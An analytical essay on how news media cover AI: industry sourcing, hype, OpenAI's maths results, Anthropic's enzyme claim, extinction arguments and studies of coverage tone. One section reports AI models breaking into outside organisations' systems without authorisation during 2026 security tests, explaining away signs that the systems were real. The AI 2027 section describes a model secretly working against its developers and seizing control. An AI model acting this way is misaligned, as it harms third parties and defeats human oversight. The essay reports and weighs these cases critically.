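The best-known evidence that industry shapes AI news comes from a 2018 study in which J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen recorded what had prompted British news articles about AI and whom the articles cited. Nielsen later summarised the results in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Of the individual sources, 33% came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The 33% may understate the companies' presence, because the researchers counted each source once and reporters quote a famous executive far more often than a typical professor.

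Nielsen argues that AI coverage is led by industry and often takes companies' claims at face value, including claims about what the technology will do. He cites a Canadian study that found the established media covered AI more as business news than as science, and quoted very few critics. He also reports that technologists complain in private of relentlessly negative coverage. Studies of tone can help to settle this disagreement.

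Source counts show who sets the subject, but not whether the article is wrong. A reporter can write a critical piece about a product launch, and a company engineer may know more about a system than anyone outside the company. Most of Nielsen's evidence also predates the boom in generative AI.

Newer research suggests that the pattern has continued. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) discusses a study by Chen, Chen and Lu of how Chinese media covered ChatGPT. Few people in China could use the chatbot, yet journalists there amplified the global excitement, especially at outlets that depend on the market for income. The journalists repeatedly used technology companies and executives as sources. The study found the same reliance on industry sources as the British study, in a very different media system and after ChatGPT's release, though one study of one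 product cannot establish a worldwide rule.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that journalists sustain hype mainly by not examining AI critically and not widening their range of sources. They also criticize leading newspapers in the United States, Brazil and the Netherlands for rarely questioning whether AI will change society. That criticism has weakened since 2025, because there is now a good deal of evidence that AI will do so. The narrow range of sources is still a problem, because even a company with real achievements will present them in the way that suits it.

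### What hype does for news organisations

Hype also persists because people in journalism can use it. *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype* (Ananny and Karr, 2025) uses the communication scholar Devon Powers's definition of hype as a "state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion". This definition is broader than exaggeration, since people can move money and staff in anticipation of something that later does happen.

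Lewis and colleagues classify the effects of hype by whether they are symbolic (affecting reputation and meaning) or material (affecting money, jobs and partnerships), and by whether they occur inside journalism or in its dealings with the outside world. The four combinations give four functions of hype, and a fifth spans all four.

| Function | Type of effect | What hype does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
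| Attentional | Symbolic, inside journalism | Makes a technology seem to deserve attention, and gives status to those who champion or reject it | A journalist gains influence as the newsroom's AI visionary |
| Orientational | Material, inside journalism | Guides spending, hiring and priorities | A newsroom hires technologists at the expense of reporters |
| Signalling | Symbolic, outside journalism | Tells the public what matters, and helps an outlet look modern | An outlet shows off its own use of AI |
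| Mobilising | Material, outside journalism | Prompts partnerships, or organised resistance to them | Publishers sign deals with OpenAI, and unions negotiate limits on AI |
| Reflexive | All four | Makes journalists reconsider what their work is for | Reporters debate which of their skills a machine can replace |

The clearest evidence on money comes from Schaetz and Schjøtt's study of an AI initiative at the Associated Press, which Lewis and colleagues summarise. Staff who described something they already wanted to do as an "AI project" found it easier to justify the work and get resources for it. Once the organisation had decided that AI was important, the label helped even if nobody believed an exaggerated claim.

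Attention to AI companies can similarly encourage promotional coverage. Much of the excitement centres on companies such as OpenAI, and Lewis and colleagues argue that the attention gives those companies more power over what journalists expect from the technology. Critics also benefit from attention, because a writer can gain authority by rejecting hype, so it may help produce dismissive coverage too.

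Partnerships create a more direct conflict of interest. Lewis and colleagues cite research on Chinese journalists who worried about their independence and sought approval before reporting critically on potential AI partners. They also list Axios among the news organisations that have worked with OpenAI. Yet Axios put the dispute over credit in its headline about the Navier–Stokes proof, so a partnership does not guarantee favourable coverage. The five functions organise such findings but do not measure how much promotional coverage each one causes.

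### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. The announcement was ambitious but fairly careful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company disclosed trying about 4,000 problems and warned that some results without a machine-checked proof could have issues.

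About 234 of the 372 results were full solutions, but a reader could easily have taken all 372 to be solved problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's own breakdown, in which the model fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. Of all the problems it tried, the model made some progress on about 9% and completely solved about 6%.

Counting the failures also raises the cost per result. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If a failed attempt cost about as much as a successful one, OpenAI paid for nearly eleven attempts per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for an advance on an open research problem.

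Most headlines were accurate about the release itself. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) kept to what the company had done, though the article's summary relied on OpenAI's own account of its methods. Other headlines emphasised how mathematicians felt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) repeated a headline from Scientific American, and Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked whether this was the "mathocalypse".

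The shock that reporters conveyed came from mathematicians. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, mentions more than three dozen who used words such as "overwhelming", "surreal" and "unprecedented". The headline of Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* went too far, however, since the model had made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it was given.

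OpenAI made its first correction within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that the error also broke. Retraction Watch's headline, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), was accurate, but a reader who saw only the word "withdraws" might have concluded that the whole release had failed. The three made up 0.4% of the total. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired another 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. About 42% of the remaining manuscripts had proofs that a computer could check, and mathematicians had to examine the rest by hand.

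The more serious criticism concerned access. In September, an independent group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI published prompts for only ten. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company replied that it needed to keep evaluating its internal models to develop better tools for mathematics and science. It also promised to fix errors quickly, keep every earlier version public, and pay for workshops and conferences on mathematics produced by AI. In its reply, OpenAI explained why it tests its models, but not why it withheld most of the prompts.

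The results are still substantial. One paper concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The unresolved zeros lie in a vertical strip of width one, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver at each edge, which narrowed towards nothing higher up the strip. The model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. As a result, the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a human who proved this would receive an "instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

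The Riemann proof superseded that result for the zeta function about six weeks later, but the October paper also covered a large family of related functions. Another manuscript showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions.

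Leech and colleagues suggest that 6 October may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, and call the success rate "insanely impressive". Their language is as excited as a press release's, but they also report the failures, the withdrawals and the missing prompts, so readers can judge whether the excitement is justified. A strong claim is not hype when the evidence for it is equally strong. A reporter who described the release as another incremental advance, to seem sober, would have misinformed readers.

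### Anthropic's enzyme system

The evidence was less complete for a discovery Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier. On 23 September the company reported that about 950 Claude agents, searching for 21 hours, had found an unusual arrangement of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of repeated sequences next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

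Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) began with the history of discoveries that transformed biology, including CRISPR, and said that Claude had needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". It included the important caveat that nobody yet knew what the system does, but opening with such discoveries encouraged readers to imagine that this one could be as important as CRISPR.

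Reporters could work quickly and still be careful. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) included the caveat in its headline and appeared less than three and a half hours after Anthropic's post. Six days later, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) compared the system to a "revolutionary" tool in its headline. The summary beneath the headline said the system might have no use, but still called the work "a major advancement" because the AI had worked mostly on its own.

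By then, other scientists had challenged both the novelty of the discovery and Claude's independence. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reprinted a New York Times story about Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. By his account, as set out in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had not published their findings but had shared some with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

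Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude was not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team could not see them. The first claim is compatible with Mestre's account, since his team had published nothing. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, according to *Anthropic’s announcement of a ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), a CNN report published 15 days after the announcement. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested.

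Anthropic's own documents lend some support to that suspicion. According to Bot Mutiny, the announcement said the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The longer technical report says that the first search ran without human intervention, but that in the next phase "the authors directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. A reporter with no special knowledge of biology could have found this difference on the first day by comparing the two documents. The technical report also says that the team had not shown that the enzyme was active.

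The biologist Lucas Harrington made a different objection, summarised in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. He argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. MIT Technology Review agreed that this was not yet a discovery, but thought it notable that a general-purpose chatbot could narrow 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying. It complained that "breakthrough or bust" are the only possible answers once people ask whether Claude itself made a discovery.

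Anthropic had encouraged that question by calling Claude the discoverer in its headline. It could more accurately have written that AI agents had picked a promising and poorly understood system out of an enormous database in less than a day. That was a considerable achievement even if a team in Copenhagen already knew about the system.

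## What does risk-focused coverage claim, and is it hype in another form?

Writers who promote AI and writers who fear it often agree about how capable it will become but disagree about whether people will stay in control of it. Because of this agreement, some critics regard risk-focused coverage as promotion in a frightening tone. Whether they are right depends partly on how good the argument for alarm is.

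### From capable systems to extinction

The best-known public warning is a single 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems. According to Fortune (2023), the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, though many industry leaders had not signed the letter asking for a pause two months earlier. The CAIS statement included no reasons and no request that anyone stop anything.

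The reasons come from an older argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI gave a popular version of it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four steps:

1. AI systems become more capable than people at almost all mental work.
2. Developers cannot reliably control which goals the systems have.
3. A system with the wrong goals gains enough power to pursue them against people's wishes.
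4. People cannot undo the result.

The first step usually relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes that many AI safety researchers expect this feedback loop to begin within a few years and quickly lead to superintelligence. He cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which the best AI systems succeed 50% of the time. That length has doubled every three to four months since 2024, or grown 8- to 16-fold a year. METR also found that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mostly because of AI itself. These findings are good reasons to take the first step seriously, at least for software,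 but they are not evidence about a system's goals.

The second step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that engineers grow an AI system more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can yet read its goals from those numbers. The system may score well for reasons its developers did not intend. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sweet food supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

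The third step holds even if the machine hates no one, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after someone switches the system off. The fourth step is that people who have lost control to a more capable system may not get a second attempt, whereas engineers can improve bridges and aircraft by studying the ones that fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. People can be worried without being that confident. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, puts the whole sequence at about 66%. At 50% a step, the probability is about 6%, and at 30% it is just under 1%. Moderate disagreements about each step therefore produce very large disagreements about the chance of extinction. The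 calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to make weapons.

In April 2025 a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the argument into a month-by-month story called *AI 2027*. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. By early 2027 it has a system that programs better than any person. By September it has an AI researcher called Agent-4 and makes a year's progress each week. Then its staff find evidence that Agent-4 has been working against them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

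The story has two endings. In one, the committee fears losing to China and keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, people give AI more and more control of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and the company builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a very small group controls the most powerful technology in history.

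*AI 2027* does not present disaster as inevitable, because both of its endings follow from a human decision. Its dates are specific enough for other forecasters to grade. But a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes that exact sequence less likely. A reader can find the theft, the committee and the weapons all implausible and still accept the four steps.

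Williams is sceptical of rapid takeoff himself. He thinks extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and expects superintelligence to be less powerful and its effects more gradual than the believers do. But he concedes that no sceptical argument he knows is decisive, and that the best ones dispute only speed and scale. Speed matters most for the fourth step. If the change takes decades, developers will have many chances to notice and correct bad goals, whereas in *AI 2027* they have a few months.

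### How small a probability is enough?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied that the journal's editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

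The usual way to compare an unlikely catastrophe with more ordinary dangers is to multiply its probability by the number of deaths it would cause. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. That figure is an average weighted by probability, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten eight billion people, Price suggests a standard closer to that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million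 flights. Some people in the AI industry think the risk is far higher than that. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gives extinction more than a 10% chance within a decade, Fortune (2026) reported.

| Chance of killing 8 billion people | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | Hubinger's estimate for the next decade | More than 800 million |
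| 1% | NASA engineers' estimate for a shuttle launch | 80 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management's target for a shuttle launch | 80,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Price's comparison with commercial flights | 800 |

Price does not argue that AI will cause extinction. His point concerns the burden of proof. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one is so much worse. Similarly, people who want to set the extinction argument aside need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it, and *Nature* did not offer any. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future dangers. (Whether warnings of extinction actually distract readers from immediate harms is something experiments can test.)

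Critics reply that the probabilities are invented. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate, and anyone who multiplies a made-up chance by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. However small a chance you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough to outweigh it.

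Price has two answers. First, NASA had no large statistical trials either, so its managers had to rely on engineers' judgement. Refusing to estimate a risk does not avoid a decision, because doing nothing is also a choice. Second, the mugger's trick depends on tiny probabilities, and the ones people claim for AI are far from tiny.

The first answer is good. The second is weaker, because a mugger could also claim a 10% chance. The AI argument deserves more attention than the mugger's because people can examine its steps and find evidence for or against each one. Its stakes are also limited if writers count only people now alive, but some add everyone who might ever be born. With ten million billion future lives at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction gives an expected loss of 10 million lives, so huge stakes again make up for a tiny probability, as they do in the mugger's argument.

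A government could not choose a policy from the probability of extinction alone, even if that probability were well founded. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. In a world of 8 billion people, that would save 8 million expected lives. But about 60 million people die every year, and if AI medicine could prevent a tenth of those deaths, the delay would lead to 6 million deaths. If it cut the risk by only half as much, it would do more harm than good. The risk figures and the share of preventable deaths are invented, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. The calculation is therefore a much better argument for studying the danger than for any particular policy.

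### Are the warnings advertising?

In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for technology criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts a company's account of what its product can do, but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. The company's claims then reach the public through its opponents, who seem to have no reason to exaggerate. Bender and Hanna argue similarly in *The AI Con* that people who promise salvation and people who predict doom are alike, since both assume that all-powerful machines are coming.

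*Nature*'s editors, quoted by Price, thought such talk helped technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". By contrast, the venture capitalist David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow (Fortune, 2026). Another critic in the same article complained that Amodei had turned the public against AI and increased opposition to new data centres.

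Different companies could gain from fear in different ways, so these accusations don't strictly contradict each other. But if weaker regulation, stronger regulation and lost business all count as signs of a marketing plan, it is hard to imagine what evidence would suggest there wasn't one.

Some evidence supports the charge of hype. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) described both companies proposing ways to slow the whole industry while they prepared to sell shares. Anthropic would suspend development only if no competitor took advantage, a condition few people expected to be met soon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

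Other evidence fits poorly with the view that these warnings are marketing. Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026 while backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which few companies would want to advertise. Many people who give the same warning also have no AI product to sell. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. In October 2025 he and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, signed a further statement against superintelligence, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defended that statement in The Daily Beast as "simply a proposal to require adequate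 safety measures".

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt blames what she calls the "AI panic" on two overlapping movements and their donors more than on company marketing. One is the rationality movement, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong. The other is effective altruism, whose members try to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. She says the movements' biggest funders were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and that reporters who quote warnings of catastrophe seldom mention these donors. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021.

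Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. Those are sensible questions about any source, though the answers can be complicated, since all three donors she names also invested early in Anthropic. News organisations can also profit from alarm without any help from an AI company. She reports that a *Guardian* article on worst-case scenarios for AI attracted five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios.

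Her article is less useful for judging the argument itself, because she calls the scenarios "riddled with holes" but does not say what they are. Some of her evidence also counts against the advertising theory. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, boasting that ideas from the forum had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, some of those executives were probably worried about AI before they had much to sell.

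A motive for giving a warning does not determine whether the warning is true. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people fear fires, but the danger of fire is real. The company's interest is a reason not to rely on its word alone. The same applies to Anthropic, but the extinction argument does not depend on Anthropic's word.

### The case against Anthropic

Some of the people most worried about AI have accused Anthropic of using safety as advertising. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges.

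Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that CAIS cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) also cites the company's share prospectus, which disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, wrote that Anthropic's executives "wear two faces", warning the public about self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage.

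More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included Price and Soares, but also Gary Marcus, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that superintelligence is close, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement. The signatures therefore show broad agreement about one company's conduct but very little about the chance of extinction.

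The organisers think that Anthropic profits from its warnings, as a believer in criti-hype would expect, and also that the danger is real. These beliefs are compatible, though people often treat them as conflicting, because a company can advertise with a true statement.

Anthropic's participation in the AI race doesn't prove that its leaders are insincere, either. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe. He calls this an excuse for taking back a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. A company that feared its rivals' carelessness would have a reason to stay ahead of them, but one that wanted only money would behave in much the same way and could give the same explanation. Anthropic's participation is therefore weak evidence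 of what its leaders believe.

A better test would be whether the company supports rules that bind everyone, including itself, and the record on that is mixed. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) describes staff, including some senior executives, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. But the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic would not back a major California AI safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Anthropic's general reply to critics, reported by The Next Web, is that it has always been open about the risks and builds some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

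### How headlines treated the 2026 security tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. The coverage described real events, and comparing it with the companies' own findings shows where it went too far.

In the first case, OpenAI's systems entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Associated Press story *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) began by comparing the event to science fiction, and quoted Soares calling it a "warning shot". Axios had a much plainer headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

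The dramatic version was partly right. OpenAI's models had got out of an isolated test environment, and the company called the incident "unprecedented". But "rogue" and "free from human control" suggest that the models had abandoned their instructions for some purpose of their own. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* includes OpenAI's finding that they were looking for a solution to the test problem, which means they were still doing the assigned task, though by means nobody had authorised.

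Many readers would not have known that Anthropic's case was different. Anthropic explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a setup mistake had left its tests connected to the internet. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, and it found no deliberate attempt to escape. Yet the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) attributed the claim of an escape to Anthropic. The article also said that Anthropic had described its models as having "broken out", a phrase the company had used only for OpenAI's models, though it explained the mistake correctly further down. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) was about as long, and it was both alarming and accurate.

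Later coverage tended to lose the differences between the two companies' cases. The headline of The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) treated them alike, and The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) presented them as a general trend. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* opened by saying that every frontier model seemed to have launched "a devastating attack". In its July review, Anthropic had found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked in its headline whether the disclosure was a "real worry or marketing".

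Anthropic's first account also had a serious flaw. In July the company described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" (a fault in the test setup) than a failure of the models' training. It withdrew that judgement in September after a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident. Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly kept trying to finish the task. When researchers reran the most serious case and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

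The July headlines were wrong about an escape, but Anthropic was also wrong to put most of the blame on the setup. A reporter who had carefully copied the company's explanation would not have reported an escape but would still have blamed mainly the setup.

The September findings are modest evidence for the second step of the extinction argument. Anthropic had trained these models to behave well, and its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The findings don't support the third step, because the models kept to their assigned exercises, did not try to hide what they had done, and showed no sign of seeking power for any other purpose.

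## Which kind of coverage dominates the news?

In most of the countries researchers have studied, the typical article about AI covers a company, a product or a new use for the technology, and its tone is neutral or mildly favourable. Warnings of catastrophe are a small part of what newspapers print about AI. The big North American newspapers are more critical, and news outlets around the world seem to have become more critical in 2026. Hardly any researchers have counted promotional, dismissive and risk-focused articles directly, so these conclusions come from content analyses of tone, topics and frames.

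### Favourable or unfavourable?

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), the most detailed study of American newspapers, covers 208 articles about AI that three elite dailies published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Three graduate students recorded whether each article dwelt mainly on AI's benefits or on its drawbacks, which included technical failings as well as dangers. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. But nearly half of the articles came from the *Wall Street Journal*, whose coverage was much more favourable than that of the other two newspapers.

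| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |

If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42% to 40%.

Even the favourable articles were seldom excited. Most contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier ones, though the complaints were more common than the promises. About 57% of the articles described AI working well and 53% described its shortcomings; some did both. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly about benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

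These newspapers were clearly not just promoting AI, but the year was a quiet one for AI coverage. Vicsek and colleagues also counted the three papers' AI articles by year, and found a peak in 2019, a dip, and then a surge in 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit that covers a longer period, from June 2020 to September 2023, including ChatGPT's first ten months. They looked at the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, and found fascination with ChatGPT but also repeated comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons. All three papers tended to assume that AI would transform society, though nobody could say how. The researchers call this attitude "open-ended technological inevitability".

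Magalhães faults journalists despite this finding. He argues that they helped the big technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. If he is right, an article can help the industry without praising it, and counting positive and negative articles won't measure this effect.

Business coverage is more positive. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) coded 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and judged 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. In the trade press, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in national news media. Among articles about costs and productivity, 72% were positive, while 78% of the few articles about companies that use little or no AI were negative.

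The three authors, all journalists, judged each article only by its headline and subheading. In a trial with ten articles and a five-point scale for tone, all three gave the same answer only a quarter of the time, so they cut the scale to three points. Their "negative" label covers more than criticism of AI. One example is the headline "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", which implies that the technology is worth having.

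The most recent figures suggest that coverage has become more negative. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, a report for the media-measurement firm CARMA, analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, drawn from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. Positive articles made up 47% of the total, down from 57% in 2025, and negative articles made up 28%, up from 13%. (The positive share is slightly less than half, although Marketing-Interactive wrote that positive coverage was still in the majority.) Sanchis attributes the change to stories about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and military uses of AI, which multiplied after the war between the United States and Iran began.

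CARMA, which advises companies on public relations, covered only 37 markets in its 2025 figures, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. But the eight new markets can't easily explain the change. If every market had equal weight and the original 37 had stayed the same, about 97% of the articles in the new ones would have had to be negative.

### A special fear of AI, or a habit of North American news?

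North American newspapers could be harder on AI because their journalists fear it, or because they are hard on everything. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 other articles, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled each article's tone and summed up its moral in a sentence and a few keywords. The researchers used eight versions of their instructions because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. They then estimated how likely an article in each group was to be negative.

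| Chance that an article is negative | AI stories | Other stories |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China, India and the Middle East | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American outlets' AI stories were about 8 percentage points less likely to be negative than their other stories. These outlets were more negative than the other outlets by a similar amount whatever the subject, with a gap of 18 to 20 points for AI stories and 16 to 26 points for other stories. Their more negative coverage of AI therefore doesn't show that their journalists have a special fear of it.

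Negative stories were also a minority in North America. The study's coefficients imply that about a quarter of the AI stories there were positive and 42% were neutral. In each of the other three regions, more than half were positive.

Piper and Pearman also classified a story's moral as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "privacy" or "responsibility". North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than AI stories from elsewhere. Among stories with the same tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points. About two-thirds of the gap is therefore associated with a more negative tone, which North American outlets also use for other subjects.

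The remaining 5-point gap did not depend on any single newspaper, since it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when the researchers left out each one in turn. It comes from the comparison with China and India, because Middle Eastern outlets were about as likely as North American ones to draw a cautionary moral when the tone was the same.

The choice of comparison articles weakens the conclusion, because they are not a random sample of ordinary news. They came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and were the results in which AI was not a central topic, including some accidental matches, such as stories about Air India.

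The second problem is that, under the instructions printed in the paper, the models judged how each story presented AI, which can differ from the story's overall tone. If the models received the same instructions for the comparison articles, the 40.8% partly measures how AI comes across in articles that barely mention it. The adjustment for tone would also be too strong, because it would remove some of the concern about AI that the study was meant to isolate. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that such an adjustment can't establish causes. A general habit still explains their numbers better, but a firm test would need randomly chosen news stories and a separate measure of their overall tone.

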